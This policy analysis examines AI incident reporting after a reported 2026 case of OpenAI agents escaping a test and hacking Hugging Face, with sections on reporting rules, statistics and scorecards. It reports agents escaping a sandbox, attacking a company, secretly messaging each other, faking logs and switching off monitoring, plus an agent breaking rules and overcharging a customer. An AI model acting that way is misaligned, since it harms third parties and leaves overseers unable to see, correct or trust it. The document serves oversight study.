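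The attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 under other laws. He says in his complaint that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Two days later the state published recommendations for stronger AI laws, including wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

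### Why the hack fell outside the definition

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so the hack would raise the same doubts in all three states.

| Type of critical safety incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
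| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

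The first three types all require actual harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. Late amendments to SB 53 added the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Without that requirement, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack as a loss of control.

The fourth type has three conditions, and in July Arnold and Llerena found each of them in doubt. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, and nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests.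 The article describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, and nothing suggests it was trying to get the models to deceive it.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The hack showed that the models could attack a real company without instructions, but it caused no known injuries and limited financial damage, far below 50 deaths or $1 billion.

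The evidence of deception became stronger after the state gave its opinion. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That seems closer to the fourth type, since it apparently didn't happen in a test, but somebody would still have to decide whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

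The developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported, and a test with several conditions makes silence more likely. Suppose the test has three independent conditions, and the developer's lawyers think each is 60 percent likely to be met. The chance that all three are met is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The lawyers can therefore believe that each condition is probably met and still advise the company that it probably doesn't have to report.

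### A narrow duty or a wide one

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity problems. That limit is reasonable, because AI companies suffer phishing attacks and software faults like any other business, and an emergency office that received a report on each of them might overlook the one that needed a quick response.

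The state would hear about an event that killed 50 people even if the developer didn't report it. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments would therefore learn little new from a duty to report only such events. They would require reports of events that people can learn from, including unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures. They also object that a company may need to investigate an event to tell whether it involved deception or increased risk, even though the report is meant to start that investigation.

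The Hugging Face case supports a wider reporting duty, because the breakouts in the weeks before the hack were the most useful warning and hurt nobody. A wider duty might have brought some of them to the state's attention before the hack, but only if OpenAI had understood what it was seeing, and apparently it hadn't.

OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web reports that developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could both get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI used a wider test when it decided which organizations to warn. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that it sent notices where its models had bypassed security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed websites.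 Some of the events behind those notices would therefore probably fall outside OpenAI's proposed extension.

The table compares three possible duties. The widest is a hypothetical duty to report any loss of control or disabled safeguard, whether or not anyone is harmed.

| Event in 2026 | SB 53 today | OpenAI's proposal | Any loss of control or disabled safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack of Hugging Face | Not covered, according to the state | Covered | Covered |
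| Hijacking of a German website | Not covered, according to Mission Local | Covered if confidential information was at risk | Covered |
| OpenAI model that left its test environment and posted on GitHub | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Agents that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring | Doubtful | Not covered | Covered |

The EU already has a wider reporting duty on paper. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, generally within five days, even if nobody is injured.

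California's recommendations are not law yet. Moses notes that new bills there usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028 unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure.

### What zero incidents can prove

Suppose a developer monitors 300 runs of an agent and finds no incidents. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. Statisticians therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. For *n* clean runs, the highest rate that is still plausible is the solution of:

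(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This shortcut is called the rule of three. The table applies it to different numbers of runs and shows how the results change if the monitor catches only half of all incidents.

| Monitored runs with no incident | Highest plausible rate | If the monitor catches half | Incidents the first rate allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95,000 |
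| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| Unknown | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A report of zero incidents shows nothing if nobody knows how many runs the developer monitored, because the developer may have monitored none. Even 300 monitored runs without an incident are less reassuring than they sound when a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and they may not be. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, many of them after finding a shared message board. Anyone who counted them as 700 separate trials would badly misjudge how much evidence they provide. Similarly, a developer that runs the same easy task 300 times learns mostly about that task.

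The monitored runs must also resemble the ones that worry the overseer and cover the same period. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test that led to the hack, so 300 clean runs with those safeguards on would have provided little evidence about that test. OpenAI let outside investigators study 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. A clean result for those 18 days would have provided no evidence about May.

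Silence from a whole company is even weaker evidence. In July, KQED warned that the lack of similar disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had no such incidents, and Meta disclosed one within days.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

An overseer with two lists of incidents can estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

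Suppose a company reports 20 incidents in a year, outsiders find 15, and 5 are on both lists. The company reported 5 of the 15 that outsiders found, or one in three. If it reported one in three of all incidents, its 20 reports imply a total of 60:

total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different incidents, so the other 30 are on neither list. The estimate depends on four assumptions:

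- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
- The overseer can tell when two entries describe the same incident.
- An incident on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every incident had the same chance of appearing.

The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few matches. A common correction for small samples lowers it to 55, and the 95 percent range runs from about 30, the number of incidents already seen, to a little over 80.

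The third assumption is the most likely to fail. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the hack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), identifies OpenAI's models and their motive, which the public learned from OpenAI. A list that draws on a company's own announcements will overlap too much with the company's list, which makes the estimate too low. If 3 of the 5 matches above came from such announcements, outsiders found only 12 incidents independently, 2 of which the company also reported. The estimate then doubles to 20 × 12 / 2 = 120.

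The estimate can also be too high. If the company mostly reports events inside its own network and outsiders mostly notice attacks on websites, few incidents will appear on both lists, which inflates the estimate. An incident that left no trace outside the company could not get onto the outsiders' list, so the method can't count such incidents reliably. If the company reports nothing, there are no matches and the formula fails, but the 15 incidents that outsiders found would be enough to show that the company was failing to report.

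Under SB 53, California will soon have a yearly report on incidents and another on the concerns that employees raise with the attorney general. Both will be anonymized and aggregated, so the public won't be able to match entries between them, but officials who hold the original records could.

### Nil returns

California once considered requiring something close to a nil return, which is a signed statement that there is nothing to report. According to a bill summary on Legiplex, a draft of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

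Public health systems have required reports of zero cases for decades. In countries that monitor polio, clinics report at fixed intervals even when they have seen no cases, and the World Health Organization (WHO) expects at least 80 percent of these reports to arrive on time. There is also a way to check whether the zeros are believable. Sudden paralysis in children has causes other than polio, so a working system should find at least one case from those other causes a year for every 100,000 children under 15, even where polio has disappeared. If a district reports no paralysis at all, it is probably not looking for cases.

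An AI overseer could use minor incidents in the same way. Agents often fail in small ways, such as trying to use a password they weren't given, so a large developer with working monitors should find some of these failures every quarter. If nine developers each report dozens and the tenth reports none, the overseer has a reason to inspect the tenth. Nobody yet knows the normal rate, so the first year or two of reports would have to establish it.

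The usefulness of a nil return depends on how the law defines an incident. If SB 53 had required one last summer, OpenAI could have signed it despite the Hugging Face hack by relying on the state's own reading of the law. A more useful version would include the number of runs, as in "We monitored 40,000 of our 50,000 agent runs this quarter and found no loss of control and 31 minor incidents." California could easily add this sentence to the internal-use summaries that large developers must already send it.

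### Protection for people who report promptly

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia as it approached Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

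The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, pays for the system but doesn't run it, because pilots had been reluctant to confess to their regulator.

A pilot who reports within 10 days also gets some protection. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it isn't available to anyone with another violation in the past five years.

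The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will report their own mistakes if they feel safe. This doesn't prove that the reports made flying safer, because radar, cockpit warnings and training also improved. NASA warns that because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how common a problem is. The system is therefore much better at finding new dangers than at checking whether a lack of reports means a lack of incidents.

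Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made it an offence for air traffic controllers not to report incidents, but kept the reports confidential and promised not to punish those who reported. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the year after. Flying almost certainly hadn't become 60 times more dangerous, so most of the increase must have come from the kinds of incidents that controllers had previously kept to themselves. Because Denmark changed several rules at once, nobody can say how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the duty to report.

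Both schemes mainly protect individuals, whereas SB 53 places the duty on companies. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines, which can avoid a fine if they disclose a violation before the agency discovers it and then fix the problem. Southwest Airlines abused this programme in March 2007, when it disclosed that it had flown 46 jets without required inspections for cracks, then kept flying them for days with an FAA supervisor's approval. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million. An AI developer should likewise lose its protection if it reports a faulty test environment and keeps using it.

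### Channels that the company doesn't control

Employees are the obvious alternative source of reports, but SB 53 protects fewer of them than its supporters wanted. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The special protections now cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A network engineer who notices strange traffic may not qualify. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations and so helps less when the state itself says that an incident didn't have to be reported.

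The law also limits whom a protected employee can tell. The text in AGORA lists the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but not outside evaluators. This gap became important after OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators, as Duball reports. One of them had been the company's contact for the two groups investigating the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. That may be true, and no court has found that the firings broke the law. But other employees have probably concluded that it is risky to tell an evaluator more than the company has approved. The state could extend the list of protected recipients to evaluators it has accredited.

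The evaluators depended on OpenAI in other ways. Besides accepting the 18-day window, they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did, but an overseer can't use it to judge whether OpenAI should have spoken sooner.

Victims are the most independent source of reports. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it before OpenAI had explained anything. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services only "may" review their reports, while it must review those from developers. California could learn more from victims by requiring every developer to notify the organizations its agents have harmed and to send the state a copy. State law has a similar rule for data breaches: a company that must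 notify more than 500 residents must also give the attorney general a sample of the notice. A developer would find it harder to leave an incident out of its reports if each victim knew about it.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies with automated vehicles to report crashes, with serious ones due within one day. The order also originally required companies with nothing new to report to confirm that every month. The maximum penalty for ignoring the order was $22,992 a day, up to about $115 million for a related series of violations.

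On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left out the dragging. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew about it.

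| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| November 14, 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, with an admission that it filed a false report |

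The three payments came to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company losing billions of dollars a year. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The crash itself and the company's finances contributed to these outcomes along with the omission. Still, developers have more reason to fear losing permission to operate than the $1 million maximum penalty in SB 53.

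Cruise also couldn't withhold the evidence from everyone. The taxi's cameras had recorded the dragging, the pedestrian and emergency crews were at the scene, and the Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. If an AI agent escapes inside a developer's own network, there may be no outside witnesses.

NHTSA's experience also shows that ranking companies by their reports can mislead. Some carmakers receive crash data automatically from their vehicles, while others wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA cautions that the first group may therefore report more crashes without having more, and that its totals don't account for how many miles each company's vehicles drive. Likewise, an AI developer could report the most incidents because its monitoring is excellent.

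### Too many reports

The workload from a wide reporting duty seems manageable at current numbers, although the usual objection is that it would overwhelm the agency. If ten developers each reported 100 incidents a year and an official spent three hours on each, the work would take 3,000 hours, less than two full-time jobs. But companies are using many more AI agents every year, and the number of incidents could grow much faster than the agency's budget.

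The agency can address this by asking for less information about most incidents. It might require a short notice within days of an attack on another company or a loss of control, with details later, and let companies list minor incidents in a quarterly table. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that a company could send a simple notice during an emergency and a full report after resolving it.

Unpublished summaries can hide problems. For about 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration let some makers of medical devices report malfunctions in batches that didn't appear in its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that companies had reported more than a million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000. Surgeons who checked the public database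 would have thought the staplers almost never failed. The agency ended the programme and released the data.

Regulators can also narrow a reporting duty more easily than they can widen it. NHTSA relaxed its order in 2025, after four years of reports had shown which ones were useful. It gave companies five days to report serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones. An agency that starts with a narrow duty never sees the incidents it excluded, so it has no similar evidence for deciding which to add.

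A wide duty also costs companies money. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, says that OpenAI's proposal would burden smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. This is a better argument against compulsory monitoring, which takes engineers and computing power, than against reporting. Once a company knows about an incident, SB 53 requires it to report only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A legislature could require reports from all developers but continuous monitoring only from the largest, though it would then learn less about the others.

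### Punishing the company that spoke

California sued OpenAI, which had publicly admitted its role in the hack. Another developer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been better off saying less. If enough developers think this way, each lawsuit over a disclosed incident will lead to fewer disclosures.

The case is less discouraging than it first appears. Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the public, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety practices and, as Xinhua reports, of disclosing only a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. These claims about concealment give other companies a reason to disclose more. But the suit also makes claims over the incidents themselves, which give companies a reason to disclose less, and they may not distinguish between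 the two.

A legislature could bar the state from basing a fine on a prompt and complete report, while leaving it free to act on evidence from other sources, order repairs and punish recklessness. Victims should keep their right to compensation, since they did not agree to this arrangement. Like the protection for pilots, this one should not cover deliberate violations.

The earlier California example suggests that protection and penalties work better together. In that example, reporting an incident cost a company $200,000 in preparation and $500,000 in consequences, and a company that stayed silent had a 10 percent chance of getting caught.

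| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected penalty for silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's $1 million maximum, no protection | $700,000 | $100,000 | Silence |
| Protection that cuts the consequences to $50,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | Silence |
| Maximum raised to $3 million, no protection | $700,000 | $300,000 | Silence |
| Both changes | $250,000 | $300,000 | Reporting |

The margin in the last row is small. If the chance of getting caught fell from 10 to 8 percent, the expected penalty would drop to $240,000 and staying silent would again cost less than reporting. The state would therefore still need employees, victims and inspectors who could tell it what a company had left out.

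## Unanswered questions in scorecards and evaluations

When a company leaves a question blank on a voluntary scorecard's survey, the grader has no legal power to demand an answer but still has to record something, and its choice of what to record works as a default rule.

### Four answers out of ten

Suppose a grader sends two firms the same 10 questions about their safety practices. Firm A answers 4 and passes all 4. Firm B answers all 10 and passes 7.

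| How the grader treats blanks | Firm A | Firm B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 100% | 70% | A |
| Counts them as failures | 40% | 70% | B |
| Shows the range of possible scores | 40% to 100% | 70% | Unsettled |

A would tie with B if it passed 3 of its 6 unanswered questions, and would overtake B if it passed 4. A grader who ranks A first is therefore assuming that A would pass more than half of the questions it chose not to answer.

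If the grader excludes blanks, B can also raise its score from 70 to 100 percent by deleting its three failing answers. Excluding a blank is appropriate only when the question doesn't apply to the firm or the reason for the blank is unrelated to the answer, such as when the grader's software lost a page. If three of A's blanks are for questions that don't apply to it, the grader can drop those and count the other three blanks as failures, which gives A 4 out of 7, or 57 percent.

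Counting blanks as failures suits decisions that can't wait and public rankings meant to get companies to answer. For example, a hospital that buys only from firms scoring at least 60 percent should turn A down for now, because A hasn't shown that it qualifies. Reporting the range suits a researcher who wants to state exactly what is known, but it often produces no ranking, and A will quote the upper end in its marketing.

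Even when blanks count as failures, a firm has no reason to admit a failure, since a blank also scores zero and attracts less attention. Partial credit for admitted failures would help. If each earned a quarter of a point, a firm with seven passes and three admitted failures would score 7.75 out of 10, and would drop to 7 if it left those three answers blank.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

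*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 items, such as the energy they used in training or how they test for risks. A developer gets a point for each adequate disclosure and nothing for a blank. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, although 55 of the items were new and some others were stricter than before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

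Because this index measures transparency, a zero for silence is accurate. Sensibly, a developer that doesn't have a figure can still earn the point by saying so and naming who has it, such as the cloud company that knows how much energy the training used.

The index is less consistent about companies that don't take part. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and 7 prepared reports (30 percent), compared with 14 of 19 (74 percent) the year before. The researchers scored six of the others from public information and left out the remaining ten. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part and have no score, but xAI, which also sent no report, scored 14. One company declined because it said it was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. The average for all 23 companies would be 23 if the ten unscored companies had each scored zero, and 66 if they had each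 scored 100.

A blank can also mean that the grader missed something. For the six companies without reports, the team had an AI agent repeat its search. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed for 13 items per company, and missed information that the team had found for 8. All 13 developers could then dispute their draft scores, and the average score rose by 9.71 points as a result. Graders should therefore show companies their zeros before publishing them.

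### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gather public evidence and send each company a 35-question survey, and a panel of seven experts assigns the grades. Five of the nine companies answered the survey for the summer 2026 edition. Five of eight had answered the previous one, according to Fortune (2025).

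| Company | Answered the survey | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 |

The companies that answered the survey average 1.83, compared with 0.58 for those that didn't. Most of that gap is probably because companies that do little about safety also have little to say about it. But not answering also lowers a company's score directly, since answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If all ten counted equally, full marks for answering would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That would have put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, and probably lifted xAI, which had answered in earlier editions,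 from an F to a D minus.

Nobody outside the panel can tell how much a blank answer lowers a company's grade, because each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator and the individual grades are confidential. The survey included 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, which are graded under governance and accountability. Z.ai answered the survey and got an F in that area, while Alibaba didn't answer it and got a D minus.

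Companies also benefit when they all stay silent about the same thing, because a grader may drop the question. For example, the Future of Life Institute doesn't assess how much developers spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A grader could instead keep the question and report that no company disclosed the answer. The transparency index does something similar by keeping an item on how far a model's training data overlaps with its test questions, although no company has disclosed this adequately.

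### CDP's F

The nonprofit CDP, once called the Carbon Disclosure Project, has much more experience grading companies that don't respond. Each year it asks companies about their effects on the climate, forests and water, on behalf of investors and large customers. Its scores run from A to D minus. Companies that don't disclose, or that supply too little information, typically receive an F, according to the British standards company BSI. CDP's own help page labels them "did not disclose".

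CDP has explained that an F doesn't mean a company has failed to look after the environment. Many readers who see an F below a D will assume it does, so the plain label is better.

CDP is harsher than the transparency index on single unanswered questions. BSI warns companies that they lose points for blank fields, though not for questions that don't apply, and that answering "unknown" can cap their score. It advises them to give an estimate and explain their method. This probably gets CDP more numbers, but it also gives companies that don't know the answer a reason to guess.

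There is little evidence that the F itself leads companies to respond. The number of companies disclosing grew from a few hundred in 2003 to more than 22,100 in 2025, according to CDP, but over the same period more investors and customers asked for the data and more governments required it. Many companies evidently tolerate an F. In 2022 CDP gave one to over 29,000 companies, including ExxonMobil and Berkshire Hathaway, while about 18,700 disclosed.

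CDP has had more visible success with letters. It reports that companies are about twice as likely to disclose after investors write to them directly, though the investors may pick companies that seem likely to agree. An organization that grades AI companies might get more answers by persuading a few of their large customers to send its survey than by lowering the grade for silence.

### Two columns

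The main objection to scoring silence as zero is that readers can't tell that zero from one given for bad practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem. Its report recommends that xAI build a substantial safety team, on the grounds that there is no evidence of a meaningful one. But xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, which asks about safety teams, so it may have a team it hasn't described. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that xAI and Midjourney share nothing about how they reduce their models' risks. A customer needs to know whether these companies take no precautions or just haven't published them, because in the second case the customer could get the information with a phone call.

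A grader can publish two columns, one for how much a firm answered and one for how good the answers were. Firm A would get "4 of 10 answered" and "4 of 4 passed", and firm B "10 of 10 answered" and "7 of 10 passed". The ratings company S&P Global separates the two over time. A question in its sustainability assessment may at first earn points for disclosure alone and later for performance as well, according to its *How to access and interpret your CSA results*.

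Two columns are more accurate than one grade, but firm A can still advertise a perfect pass rate. Many customers would believe it, given how readily people in experiments trusted blank cards. The grader can print counts instead of percentages, and refuse to rank a firm on quality until the firm has answered, say, 8 of the 10 questions. If readers insist on a single grade, the grader can count blanks as failures and print both columns underneath.

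### Missing outputs

Tests of AI systems also have missing results, because an agent may crash, run out of time or never submit its work. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks each. Every task specifies the files the agent must produce, and a run missing any of them doesn't meet the task's requirements.

Another AI model did some or all of the marking on 108 of the tasks, and it sometimes gave credit for work that didn't exist. One agent wrote the correct answer inside text that looked like a command to save a file, but it never saved one, and the marker gave it full credit. The researchers reviewed suspicious scores and reset 143 to zero. In a sample of 100 runs, these corrections halved the average difference between the automated scores and those of human experts.

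A zero is fair if the test measures whether a user would get the file they needed, but it is weaker evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues examined 333 runs that scored zero and found that in 90 of them (27 percent) the main fault was that the agent hadn't finished in time or hadn't written the required file. Such faults accounted for 39 percent of the failures by models the researchers ran on their own hardware, but only 16 percent of those by models they used through commercial services. They had limited the models on their own hardware to a fairly short working memory, so some of those zeros may reflect the setup more than the model.

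Models that can't read images didn't get zeros on the 71 image tasks, which didn't apply to them. This is reasonable, but it can distort an overall average. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which took only the text tasks, scored 76.0 percent. The related MiMo-V2.5 scored 75.5 percent on text and 62.1 percent on the harder image tasks, or 71.4 percent overall. The text-only model looks almost five points better, mostly because it didn't take the image tasks. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by listing text and image averages separately.

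Scoring a missing output as zero penalizes it only when higher scores are better. On safety tests that measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a server, a zero makes the model look safe. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, fails in 60 and crashes in 30. Its success rate is 10 percent if crashes count as failures, 14 percent if the evaluator leaves them out, and 40 percent if they count as successes. The evaluator should rerun the 30 crashed attempts and, until then, report a range of 10 to 40 percent.

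### Patients who leave a trial

Medical researchers often count patients who drop out of a trial as treatment failures. In trials of ways to quit smoking, for example, they usually assume that anyone they can't reach is smoking again. Whether this is cautious depends on who drops out. In each of two hypothetical trials, 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo.

| | Finished | Improved | Success rate among finishers | Success rate if drop-outs are failures |
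|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, drug | 70 | 42 | 60% | 42% |
| Trial 1, placebo | 90 | 36 | 40% | 36% |
| Trial 2, drug | 90 | 45 | 50% | 45% |
| Trial 2, placebo | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30% |

In trial 1, many patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects. Counting those patients as failures is cautious for a regulator deciding whether to approve the drug, and it cuts the drug's advantage from 20 points to 6.

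In trial 2, many patients guessed that they were taking the placebo and left to try something else. Patients who finished did equally well in both groups, but counting drop-outs as failures gives the drug a 15-point advantage. If the patients who left would have done as well as those who stayed, the drug works no better than the placebo and the whole advantage comes from the scoring rule.

The assumption can never make a group look better than it really did, but a trial compares two groups, so making the placebo group look worse makes the drug look better.

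Counting A's blank answers on a scorecard as failures is cautious if a buyer only wants to know whether A meets a minimum standard. But in a ranking of A against B, it helps B, which is unfair if A has good practices but too few staff to fill in forms.

Statisticians check how much a trial depends on such an assumption with a *tipping-point analysis*, which finds how well the missing patients would have to do to change the conclusion. In trial 2, the drug's advantage disappears if 15 of the 40 patients who left the placebo group would have improved and all 10 who left the drug group are still counted as failures. That is quite plausible, so nobody should trust the result. For firms A and B, the tipping point is 3 of A's 6 blanks. A grader could print that number beside the ranking so readers can judge how likely it is.

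### Benchmark results that developers choose

A questionnaire at least shows which questions a company skipped. When a developer announces a model with a chart of five benchmark results, readers can't tell whether the developer ran only those five tests or many more.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Developers could keep scores they disliked off the public ranking. The site disputed parts of the study, but picking the best of many scores inflates the result. If 27 versions are equally good and luck moves each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

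A grader can choose its list of tests before the models come out and print "not reported" wherever a result is missing. If the public can use the model, somebody else can run the missing test. The AI Safety Index grades current harms partly on safety benchmarks run by outside researchers. Alibaba got a C minus in that area without answering the Index's survey, the same grade as Z.ai and a better one than Meta. Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, so the grader still needs a default for scoring missing results on those models.

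### Runs that no check flagged

An evaluator can have every output and still miss failures, because each test detects only certain kinds. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, studied 456 recorded runs of an AI agent handling customer service for a telecoms company. Huang added one check at a time and counted the runs that at least one check had flagged.

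| Check added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own test | Whether the agent reached the required result | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of the company's written rules | 391 |
| Support check | Claims and sales that the agent's own information didn't support | 401 |
| Monitor | Early signs that a run will fail | 407 |

The benchmark's own test passed 225 runs, and the other checks flagged 176 of those (78 percent). Some of the flags are false alarms or small lapses in procedure, but others are more serious. The company's rules forbade the agent from restoring a phone line after seeing that the contract had ended. The agent saw this in 32 runs and restored the line anyway in 30, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. In another run, which the benchmark had already failed on its outcome, the agent told a customer they had plenty of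 data left and then charged them $2 for more. The rule checker missed the sale because it broke none of the written rules, but the support check caught it.

No check flagged the remaining 49 runs. Huang says they are "not evidence of compliance", since an agent could have failed in a way none of the four checks covers. The increase from 231 to 407 flagged runs is a good reason to take this seriously, because anyone who had stopped after the benchmark's own test would have called almost half of the runs clean.

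More checks help only if they test for different things. Huang trained the monitor on the benchmark's verdicts, and it caught 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had marked as failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. An evaluator who treated its agreement with the benchmark as independent confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice. Repeated runs can also be mistaken for independent evidence. The agent never broke the rule against making several tool calls in one message in 456 runs, but those runs were 114 tasks repeated four times. If only the tasks count as independent, the true rate of violations could be as high as 2.6 percent, about four times the upper limit for 456 independent runs.

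Huang's record-keeping also distinguishes a check that ran and found nothing from one that was set up but never run, and it lists the requirements that no check covers. A safety scorecard could use the same entries: "violation found", "checked, none found", "not checked" and "no test exists". The last two would show the developer what evidence is missing, as undecidable verdicts on agents' logs do, whereas a blank or a tick would hide it.
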